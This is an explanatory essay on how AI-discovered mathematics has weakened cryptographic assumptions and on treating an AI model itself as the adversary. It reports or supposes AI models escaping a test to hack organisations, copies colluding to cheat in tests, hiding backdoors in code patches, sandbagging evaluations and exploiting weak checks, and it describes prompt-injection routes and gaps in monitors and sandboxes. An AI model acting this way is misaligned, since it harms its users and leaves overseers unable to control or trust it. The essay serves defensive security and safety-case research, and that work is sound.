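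Years of study are an imperfect measure of this evidence. The attack on SIKE relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed. The theorem was available the whole time people were studying SIDH, but they had not thought of using it. A failure to find an attack thus reflects which methods the searchers knew, and AI systems that have read most of the mathematical literature are a new kind of searcher. In September 2026, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" that AI systems might break.

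*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes an optimistic case that confidence must rest "not on the absence of attacks" but on systems' ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to evolve. However, a system withstands scrutiny when the people examining it find no attack, so we still need to know how hard they looked and what methods they used.

### What AI systems overturned in 2026

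We can now check how far to trust decades of expert agreement. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI models. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes algorithms among them that multiply n-digit integers, and compute the Fourier transform of n numbers, in fewer than about n log n steps. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and fast multiplication depends on it. The n log n barrier had stood since the 1960s. David Harvey, who helped find the best earlier multiplication algorithm, noted that month that mathematicians had widely believed it was optimal.

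The initial improvement was tiny. It replaced log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999 (the number of nines is approximate), which for a number with 2^64 digits saves less than one part in two trillion. A much larger improvement for the Fourier transform followed in November. But even instant multiplication would not make factoring easy. Multiplying two 2,048-bit numbers by the school method takes about 2^22 operations on single bits, so an attack that consists of such multiplications could become at most about 2^22 times faster. NIST estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about 2^112 operations, so that speedup would still leave about 2^90.

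The results matter more as evidence about expert belief, but here too the comparison with factoring is loose. The belief that an algorithm is optimal is much easier to disprove than the belief that factoring a 2,048-bit number is infeasible, because the slightest improvement disproves the first and only an enormous one disproves the second.

Experts had also underestimated how hard some problems are. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes only slightly more than n^2 steps. OpenAI proved in November that the true exponent is 9/4. The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture from the 1970s, VP ≠ VNP. VP ≠ VNP implies that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a certain function of a matrix (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my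 kitchen*, 2026). AI may therefore replace some hardness assumptions with theorems. However, these proofs don't cover factoring, and cryptography needs problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys, not just in the worst case.

One overturned belief, the exponential time hypothesis, was itself a hardness assumption. It says, roughly, that no algorithm can do much better than exponential time at deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a set of logical conditions. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and researchers have used the refutation to attack some lattice problems in slightly less than exponential time.

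A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given position. Most of the new quantum-resistant standards use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys short but may also help an attacker. On 30 November Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. Its running time is about n^(log n), far below exponential for large n. However, CIRG calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions of the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so older attacks still need far fewer operations. The speed-up appears only as n grows, and these standards keep n at 256, adding more components to increase security. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and its other results support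 the security of lattices without the pattern.

HAWK, a younger lattice scheme for digital signatures, did worse. It had survived two years of expert review for NIST. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worked on HAWK for about 60 hours, largely alone, and found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves the scheme's effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK.

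**Factoring and elliptic curves.** *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that November rumours of an AI model breaking RSA were false. On 5 December, however, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected systems, but said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Since the companies want everyone to move to those standards faster, the older public-key systems seem most likely to be affected, but outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses involve factoring, elliptic curves or something else. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) mentions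 a rumoured attack on elliptic curves. For a curve with n points, it would take about n^(1/3) steps, compared with about n^(1/2) for the best known method.

So far, AI has badly damaged a young assumption, weakened the long-term case for structured lattices, and found undisclosed flaws in something people use. This makes "experts have tried for decades" weaker evidence than it seemed a year ago, because a machine can now try in a weekend attacks that the experts had not tried. It doesn't show that factoring is easy. CIRG asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks too, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. At least until the next model is released, such reports would make "no attack was found" much more informative.

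### Managing assumptions that expire

Designers who expect attacks to improve can choose longer keys than today's attacks require. NIST estimates that breaking 3,072-bit RSA takes 2^128 operations, 65,536 times as many as breaking 2,048-bit RSA. An attack would have to become that much faster before the longer key was as weak as the shorter one is now. In December 2026 the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to the new standards, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). A longer key would also offset the rumoured attack on elliptic curves, which would reduce the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to about 2^85. With a 384-bit curve, the attack would take 2^128 steps.

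A security margin protects against a faster attack of the same general kind, but not against one whose running time grows only slowly with key size. SIKE's designers proposed versions with 434-bit and 751-bit primes. Under the old p^(1/4) estimate, the larger version should have been about 2^79 times harder to break. Onuki lists times for the new attack of 62 minutes on the smaller version and 20 hours and 37 minutes on the larger, about 20 times as long.

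Quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in the same way. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers and solve the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography in polynomial time, so no practical key length would protect either system. We don't know when the assumption that these problems are hard will fail, and the only remedy is to replace the systems before it does.

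How early to switch depends on how long the secrets matter, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If a hospital encrypts a record with RSA in 2034 and must keep it private for twenty years, it relies on RSA until 2054. A forged signature is useful only while somebody accepts signatures of that kind, so the switch to new signatures is usually a little less urgent. The American timetable reflects this difference. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 requires the government's most important systems to adopt quantum-resistant key agreement by 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by 2031, and all agencies to finish by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their migrations in the first half of 2027.

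The new standards rely on newer assumptions than the old ones, so many organisations use both. In such a hybrid, two key-agreement methods each produce a secret and the final key depends on both secrets, so an adversary has to break both methods. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic curve, so the break of SIKE three years later did not expose that traffic. According to Martin, ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method.

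However, a hybrid is only as secure as its stronger component. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect elliptic curves, much of this traffic may depend on structured lattices alone. CIRG recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace any scheme quickly, and wants NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

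## Treating the AI system itself as the adversary

The adversaries considered so far were people, or programs acting for people. Like a cipher, an AI system has to withstand hostile people, but it also produces plans and actions that nobody wrote in advance. Its developers may therefore want to know how much harm it could do if it were the adversary.

### Five possible adversaries

Most recent work on the security of AI systems concerns agents, which run a language model in a loop and let it use tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. At least five adversaries could turn an agent to harmful ends:

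| Adversary | What it can touch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The prompt | Talks the model into helping with a crime |
| Third party who plants text | Web pages, emails and files that the model will read | Hides an order to forward the whole mailbox in an email |
| Thief of the weights | The weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves | Runs a private copy without safeguards |
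| Poisoner of training data | Some of the text from which the model learns | Trains the model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase |
| The model itself | The tools and outputs that its developer gives it | Hides a backdoor in software that a user asked it to repair |

The same event can have any of several causes. If an agent emails a company's passwords to a stranger, it may have been following a user's instructions, following instructions on a web page, or pursuing a goal of its own. Filtering web pages would help only in the second case.

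Attacks through planted text, usually called indirect prompt injection, work because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes agents that store planted text in long-term memory and act on it weeks later in an unrelated session. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for attacks that build up across sessions.

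### Formal models of the outside attackers

Several papers now state the powers of outside attackers as exactly as Dolev and Yao stated theirs. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, study the protocols through which agents call tools and hand tasks to each other. They start from the Dolev-Yao adversary and give him three more powers:

- **Prompt injection.** He can put instructions into a tool's output, and the model may follow them.
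- **Capability inflation.** He can forge the description of what a tool or agent is allowed to do.
- **Delegation amplification.** He can pass on more authority than he received.

Encryption doesn't prevent any of these, because an authentic message from an authentic server can still contain an instruction that the receiving model obeys. Zheng and Zhang address the third power by requiring that agent A delegate to agent B only permissions that A has. If Alice's agent may only read her calendar, it can't give a scheduling agent permission to send email from her account.

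They used a model checker, as Lowe did with FDR, to test five protocols against eleven such principles, and found 33 violations. Their models separate the adversary's actions from the protocol's own actions and from ordinary events such as a password expiring, so readers can tell whether each violation requires an attacker. Protocols can also fail in combination. For example, an instruction planted through a tool protocol can make an agent delegate too much authority through a second protocol, and analyzing either protocol alone misses this.

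Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, adapt the security game instead. Their system first learns a model from data and then uses it to answer a prompt. The prompt comes with a context, such as retrieved documents. The adversary always chooses the prompt, and wins if the answer violates a condition φ (the Greek letter phi) that stands for everything the designers want from an answer. Four flags give it further access:

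- *see_model* lets it inspect the trained model, as a thief of the weights could.
- *inject_learn* lets it change the training data.
- *inject_infer* lets it choose the context.
- *black_box* lets it try out questions on the model before it attacks.

No AI system answers well every time, so the game compares an attack with the ordinary failure rate. If the system gives acceptable answers with probability p when nobody interferes, then

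> advantage = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p)

For example, a system that fails 5% of the time without an attack and 30% of the time under attack gives the adversary an advantage of 0.25. A system is ε-secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε.

Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". Under their formula, a model that sabotaged every answer on its own initiative would count as perfectly secure, because p would be 0 and no adversary could gain any advantage. They separately require p to be high, which rules out such a model for being unreliable rather than for being an adversary.

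The adversary's success is also harder to define than in cryptography. In the encryption game, anyone can check whether the adversary guessed the right message, but Villa and colleagues accept that no program can compute φ. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, which covers malicious users and planted text but not attacks on training. A command to delete a file may be routine cleanup or an attack, depending on who gave it and why. To tell which, they rely on ideal functions that identify the input behind each action, and they acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist. A practical security claim therefore has to be about a narrower harm that somebody can check.

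### The model as an untrusted component

Another group of researchers limits what the model can do without asking who or what might misdirect it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user of a computer. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system, and the agent's tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel. A kernel refuses to open another person's files whether the request comes from a thief or a confused beginner, and an agent's software could treat the model's requests the same way.

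Existing agents fall well short of this. In all four that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls access to files has the same privileges as the code that processes input. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports experiments on three command-line agents in which a resumed session trusted a forged record and a program kept running after the agent had reported stopping it. It concludes that any real defence must be a reference monitor outside the model, a component that every action has to pass through and that allows or blocks it.

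Researchers may distrust a model without naming it as the adversary. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) concerns agents that test the security of computer systems. It calls the agent an "untrusted, stochastic component", but its adversary is whoever controls the system under test and tries to hijack the agent. In *Agent libOS* (2026), the adversary may control the model's output directly. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues go furthest and call the model itself "the ultimate adversary". They assume it may plan better than any human and knows every safety rule, but can act only through a checker it can't alter.

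### A claim that covers every goal

In the four-part form of a security claim, an assurance about a model would read:

> For every behaviour open to a model with capabilities at most C and access R, the probability of harm H is at most ε.

The system is the set of safeguards around the model, and H is the adversary's goal. C limits what the model knows and can work out, R limits what it can access, and together they define the adversary class. A behaviour is any rule that specifies what the model does in every situation, including "behave well until nobody is checking". The probability comes from things the model can't control or predict, such as which of its actions an inspector picks for review.

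The claim also has to include a period or number of uses, as the CBC MAC bound did. If a service handles a million tasks a day, an ε of one in a million per task allows about one harmful event a day.

The main advantage of a capability-relative claim is that it doesn't depend on the model's goals. It applies equally to a model that is trying to help, a model that is trying to escape, and a model that has no goals and makes mistakes, as long as all three are within C and R. A developer who instead argues that a model is safe because its goals are good has to find out what those goals are, and a model with bad goals would have good reason to behave well while people are watching.

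A claim that treats the model as the adversary can also cover some outside attackers. Planted text and poisoned data work by changing how the model behaves, and the claim holds for every behaviour. But an outsider may also give the model a password or a ready-made attack, so C and R must include whatever an accomplice could supply. The claim can't cover someone who steals the weights, because the thief decides what the stolen copy can access.

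### Example: a coding assistant without network access

Suppose a company uses a model to repair its software. For each task, the model gets a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with a copy of the code and no network connection. It returns a patch (a set of changes to the code), which an engineer reviews before the company installs it. H is the event that customer records reach an outsider within a year because of something the model did.

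The model could break out of the virtual machine. It could also hide a backdoor in a patch, which would send the records out once the code ran on the company's servers. To rule out or limit these routes, the company needs at least the following assumptions:

| Assumption | Kind |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine has no network connection | Access |
| The model can affect the company's servers only through patches that an engineer has approved | Access |
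| The model has no password for the servers | Knowledge |
| The model doesn't know which extra checks the engineer will run | Knowledge |
| The model can't break out of the virtual machine | Skill |
| No backdoor the model can write passes review with probability above 1% | Skill |

Even if all six hold, ε depends on what the company does when it catches a backdoor. If it rejects the patch and carries on, a model that makes 100 independent attempts in the year can succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Suppose instead that the company reviews one patch at a time and withdraws the model after the first backdoor it catches, a rule that limits attempts as the keypad's lock-out does. The model then gets a second attempt only if the first passes, which happens with probability at most 1%. The company can therefore claim an ε of 1% for every behaviour, including waiting for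 a good moment to try.

### Access transfers well

Access assumptions carry over from cryptography better than the others because the defender decides what the model can access and can inspect those limits without the model's cooperation. In Wu and colleagues' system, the model has to write each proposed action in a fixed format. A translator that contains no AI turns the action into a logical formula, and the action runs only if a solver finds the formula consistent with the current state and the safety rules.

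Suppose a rule limits transfers from an account to $10,000 a day. A model could try to split a larger sum into transfers of $1,000, each harmless by itself. The state includes the day's total, so the solver blocks the eleventh transfer.

Wu and colleagues prove by induction that every state the model can bring about obeys the rules:

1. The starting state obeys them.
2. A blocked action leaves the state as it was.
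3. A permitted action leads to another state that obeys them.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's skill, so C can be as large as we like, and ε is zero. But the proof assumes that the model can't bypass or alter the checker, and that each action does exactly what its formula describes. If the formula for a bank transfer includes the amount and the recipient but omits the reference field, a model could use that field to send somebody a password. The guarantee would then fail for the same reason as WPA2's, whose proof didn't cover everything the laptop did.

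*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares a guarantee of this kind with a softer defence by testing both against an attacking AI model. The guarantee is a proved boundary outside the target model that controls which actions can go ahead. The softer defence works inside the process that generates the answer, to resist planted instructions. No attacker, even one with full inside information, got an unauthorised action past the boundary. The inner defence weakened modestly under attack, and the researchers could measure its failures but not prove a limit on them. *Trident* (2026) proves a limit like the boundary's on everything an agent can ever execute, under five assumptions that include accurate descriptions of its tools and a trustworthy channel for human approval.

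Access assumptions are often weak because they depend on skill assumptions. The coding assistant has no network connection only as long as it can't break out of the virtual machine. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test and got into the systems of three organisations. Defenders can reduce this dependence with simpler barriers. For example, if they run the assistant on a computer without network hardware, they don't have to trust the virtual machine to block connections.

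Assumptions about what a model has learned are harder to check than assumptions about what it can access, since its training data may describe the company's safeguards. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the company can assume that the model has learned everything about the safeguards except a few secrets drawn at random after its training, such as passwords and the choice of extra checks.

### Skill has no unit and no hardness theory

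Cryptographers limit an adversary's running time and allow any program within that limit. This doesn't work for the coding assistant, because if the virtual machine has an exploitable flaw, there is a short, fast program that already contains the attack and breaks out. A limit on running time would not exclude this program, so C has to limit what the model can *find*. A related problem arose in Bellare's proof for NMAC, with hints that exist but that nobody knows how to compute.

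There is no accepted unit for measuring the ability to find things. Skills also don't form a single scale, since a model may be better than any engineer at finding software flaws and still be poor at deceiving a reviewer. Limiting the adversary's ability to "at most C" is therefore unclear unless C lists abilities one by one. No reduction shows that breaking out of a virtual machine would require solving a problem that people have studied for decades.

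Wu and colleagues suggest that logic could fill this gap. Gödel and Turing proved that some questions are beyond any method of proof or computation, and a safeguard based on such a limit would hold against a superhuman reasoner. But Wu and colleagues' own theorem relies on a solver that checks rules and on the model's inability to get around that solver. It doesn't use Gödel's or Turing's results.

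Some evaluators have long rated attacks without a hardness theory. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. It scores the work of inventing the attack separately from the work of repeating it. An attack that takes between a week and a month to develop gets 3 points, and 3 more if repeating it takes between an hour and a day. The guide classes attackers as experts if they can invent new techniques, and as "proficient" if they can only adjust the settings of existing ones. If the evaluators and the card's developer disagree about a score, the certification body decides.

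A developer could similarly describe C as a list of tasks with time limits and success rates, where causing H would require success at one or more of the tasks. This is probably the best available substitute for a reduction, though the step from the harm to the tasks rests on judgement rather than proof. The smartcard points also assume human attackers. A month of expert work is an obstacle for a criminal gang, but a thousand copies of a model might finish it in an afternoon.

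### The defender builds the adversary

Unlike cryptographers, AI developers create the adversary they defend against, and they work to make each model more skilled than the last, so a claim with a fixed C may not apply to the next release. Attacks on cryptography also improve, but cryptographers can often calculate how much a longer key will help, whereas nobody can calculate how much stronger a virtual machine must be to contain a more skilled model.

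Developers also have advantages over their own model that cryptographers don't have over a foreign intelligence agency. They can run the model many times in the same situation, examine its internal workings, influence what it learns, and switch it off.

*Non-adversarial principle*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, objects to the whole approach. It argues that a design has already failed if it includes a computation that searches for ways to outwit its operators. Disconnecting such an AI from the internet amounts to hoping that the search finds nothing, and the search may consider routes that no human thought of. One known route is to produce mobile-phone signals by controlling how the computer accesses its memory. The page argues that developers should first build an AI that would not misuse the internet even if it had access. The strictest version of this idea is a test of whether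 the AI would still be safe if it suddenly became omnipotent.

This is a strong argument against using containment as the main plan, but a weaker one against the capability-relative claim, because developers can assume the worst in an analysis without intending it. Arbital recommends barriers as a fallback and compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which the operators hope never to need. Engineers can judge whether such a shell is strong enough only by assuming that the core melts. Arbital also calls implementing its own principle a major open problem, and until somebody solves it, developers have to rely on barriers more than the principle recommends.

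### The evidence comes from the adversary

Developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it, but a model might deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes the evidence for C very different from the evidence that factoring is hard, where the object being tested can't deliberately distort the results.

This undermines the claim's main attraction, which is that it doesn't depend on the model's intentions. A low test score puts an upper limit on a model's skill only if the model was trying, and that depends on its intentions. Herley's asymmetry also applies here. A success in a test shows that the model has the skill, but a failure may have other causes, so it doesn't by itself establish the upper limit the claim requires.

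When the AI system itself is treated as the adversary, the best response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on its cooperation, for instance by training it to do as well as it can on the test. Developers can also rely, where possible, on assumptions about what the model can access. For example, an engineer can confirm that a computer has no network hardware without asking the model.

### Copies that act together

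A company may run thousands of copies of one model and may use some of them in its safeguards. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), OpenAI said that a group of its models had colluded to cheat in tests and that staff did not notice for weeks.

In protocol analysis, Lowe replaced any number of cooperating intruders with a single one. A developer can likewise treat all copies of an AI system as one adversary with their combined access. If ten copies of the coding assistant submit backdoors at the same time, before the company has caught any of them, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1% to as much as 9.6%.

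A reviewer that is a copy of the AI system also adds nothing to the company's guarantee. Suppose a human and an AI reviewer each miss 1% of backdoors. If their mistakes are independent, a backdoor passes both with probability 0.01%, but if the AI reviewer cooperates with the model that wrote the patch, the probability is 1%. Villa and colleagues prove that a system in which one model proposes answers and another filters them is secure if both models are secure, but a filter that cooperates with the first model doesn't meet this condition. The company could use a different developer's model as the reviewer, though it would then have to assume that the two models don't cooperate.

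### When the worst case leaves nothing useful

Rejecting every patch would protect best against backdoors, but it would make the assistant useless. The withdrawal rule also has a drawback, because it would remove honest models that write dangerous bugs by accident. A backdoor can look like such a bug, so a company that wants to make a claim about every behaviour can't assume that a bug was accidental. If an honest model wrote such a bug in one patch out of 200, and the company handled 1,000 patches a year, it would have to withdraw the model about five times a year.

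Villa and colleagues prove an extreme version of this conflict. One strict definition of privacy requires that nobody who sees a trained model can tell which of two examples its training data included. They show that an image classifier that meets this definition can't distinguish cats from dogs. Intuitively, if replacing one picture leaves no detectable trace, then replacing all of them one by one leaves almost none, so the classifier has learned nothing. Weaker definitions avoid the problem by allowing each picture a small effect, because many small effects add up. Villa and colleagues also point out that not all training data needs protection.

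Guarding against a narrower harm likewise leaves the model more freedom. *Agent libOS* does not claim to stop planted text from changing a model's plans. It only controls what the model can reach when it carries them out. The company could apply its withdrawal rule only to code that handles customer records or network connections, if it can show that no other code can affect those records or connections.

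This works less well for a general-purpose agent, because the right limits change with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and somebody has to work them out when the agent's memory may already contain text planted by an attacker. If a language model sets or enforces the permissions, the safeguard is no longer fully predictable. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a monitor refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

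## Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The company with the coding assistant assumed that its model could not break out of a virtual machine. AI developers increasingly defend such assumptions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas.

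### Claims, evidence and inability

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out this attack". Evidence consists of facts people can trust, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Authors usually divide the main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step if true. Before anyone relies on the case, its authors should answer each defeater or explain why they accept the remaining risk.

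For an AI model, the main argument can take three forms: the model lacks a capability it would need to cause the harm (an inability argument), safeguards would stop it even if it tried (a control argument), or it would not try (an alignment argument). An inability argument is the simplest capability-relative claim, because it sets the limit C so low that no behaviour within C causes the harm, whatever the model's goals.

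The older kind of safety case depends on knowledge that AI developers lack. Aircraft engineers build to a specification, so they know what each part should do, and their safety case mostly stays valid until the design changes. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and its abilities vary with the instructions and tools it receives. Lee and colleagues point out that a company using another firm's model may not know when that firm updates it.

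### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

One of the most explicit public examples is Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Phuong and colleagues published in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The setting is the company's own offices, where a scheming model might sabotage code, research or decisions. The argument has two premises:

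1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm in this way even if it tried. The first premise rests mostly on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so.

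The support for the second comes from 16 tests. Five measured stealth by giving the model an objective to reach without raising suspicion, and the researchers compared its results with people's. Eleven measured situational awareness. In one of these, a setting limited how much text the model could produce at a time, and the model could finish the task only by detecting the limit and changing the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the awareness tests. It did worse than people on three of the five stealth tests, but not on the other two.

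Google used the same argument again in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. Outside evaluators had found that it showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. An inability argument is most valuable in cases like this, where the evidence about the model's intentions is worrying, because it relies heavily on the capability tests instead of on that evidence.

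### The review of April 2026

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an external review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the natural bias of the people who wrote the case towards their own conclusion.

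Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. Two of them then checked the logic of separate branches and criticised each other's work. Others searched for counter-examples and read the studies DeepMind had cited. To weigh the test results, they asked whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

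Much of the trouble lay in the claim itself, which was vague in all four parts of a security claim:

- **The system.** It was unclear whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- **The goal.** DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was a loss above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.
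- **The adversary class.** "Basic" situational awareness and "top human-level" stealth had no precise definition.
- **The bound.** The paper's abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the diagram of the argument said that it "could not" cause it.

On the tests, the reviewers separated what Gemini 2.5 Pro did from what it could do in real use:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
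|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that these tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

One reason for the low marks is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count the eleven as about three distinct tests. For example, if a model with the capability would still fail any one test half the time, it would fail all of eleven independent tests with probability 1 in 2,048, but all of three with probability 1 in 8. Barrett and colleagues also thought that only two of the five stealth tests provided much support.

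The other reason is that a real deployment differs from the tests. A model may fail an awareness test because it stops early or uses its tools badly. In deployment, the surrounding software may give the model documents, passwords, and a memory of earlier sessions, so it doesn't need to look for the facts it had to find in the test.

DeepMind could fairly reply that the reviewers judged a research paper by the standards of a decision to deploy. The reviewers say that they could not tell whether the paper was meant as research or as support for such a decision, and that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They also praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and for listing many of the defeaters before anyone else.

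### Whether accidents refute a claim about sabotage

DeepMind's first premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed.

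The CrowdStrike outage refutes the statement as DeepMind worded it, although Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the argument only needs a narrower premise, that people who *try* to cause severe harm covertly will fail unless they are exceptionally stealthy. An accident doesn't contradict this premise, because nobody was trying to cause harm.

Accidents do make the narrower premise less plausible. A colleague who approves a change can't see the motive behind it, so if a faulty update passes every check by mistake, the same update would also pass if an employee had written it on purpose. The natural reply is that we know about this update only because it went wrong, while a huge number of others did not. A saboteur would have to know in advance which fault would get through, and might be fired after the first wrong guess.

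That reply works well against a clumsy saboteur. But it includes the concession that a saboteur mainly needs to know where the checks are weak, and a model could be excellent at finding weak checks without having top human-level stealth. Anderson and Needham's contrast between Murphy's computer and Satan's applies here, because an adversary can search for a gap that would be hit by chance only once in ten years. DeepMind had listed a related defeater, that a model might have some other superhuman skill that lets it cause harm without alerting its overseers.

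A deliberate act would be better evidence than an accident, and the reviewers mention one only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden unauthorised bets, which cost it €4.9 billion. He didn't intend the loss, but he acted covertly under ordinary oversight, and hiding the bets for so long arguably took unusual skill. Such employees are rare, but rarity is less reassuring with AI models, since a company may run thousands of copies of the same one.

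So the accidents refute a sentence in DeepMind's diagram and weaken the premise behind it, but they don't show that a model with ordinary stealth could cause a disaster on purpose.

### What 300 failures can establish

Herley's asymmetry also applies to the tests, because a success proves that a model has a skill, but a failure doesn't establish the upper limit on the model's ability that a safety case needs.

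Statistics can supply such a limit under favourable conditions. Suppose a model attempts a task 300 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

> (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

We can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situation we care about, and that the model performs as well as it can in each one.

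Even if all three assumptions hold, a 1% success rate may be too high, because a model with that rate would probably succeed at least once in 300 real attempts. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the same calculation, this would take about three billion trials without a failure, and no known method achieves it by testing alone.

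**When the test is too weak.** A model that does its best can still score below its real ability if the evaluators give it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. In its cybersecurity tests, Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds even once. It gave its older Gemini 2.0 models 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge, and gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts and better tools. A model that fails all 30 attempts may still have a success rate as high as 9.5%, and 75 failures lower this limit to 3.9%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set and none of the 13 in a newer set.

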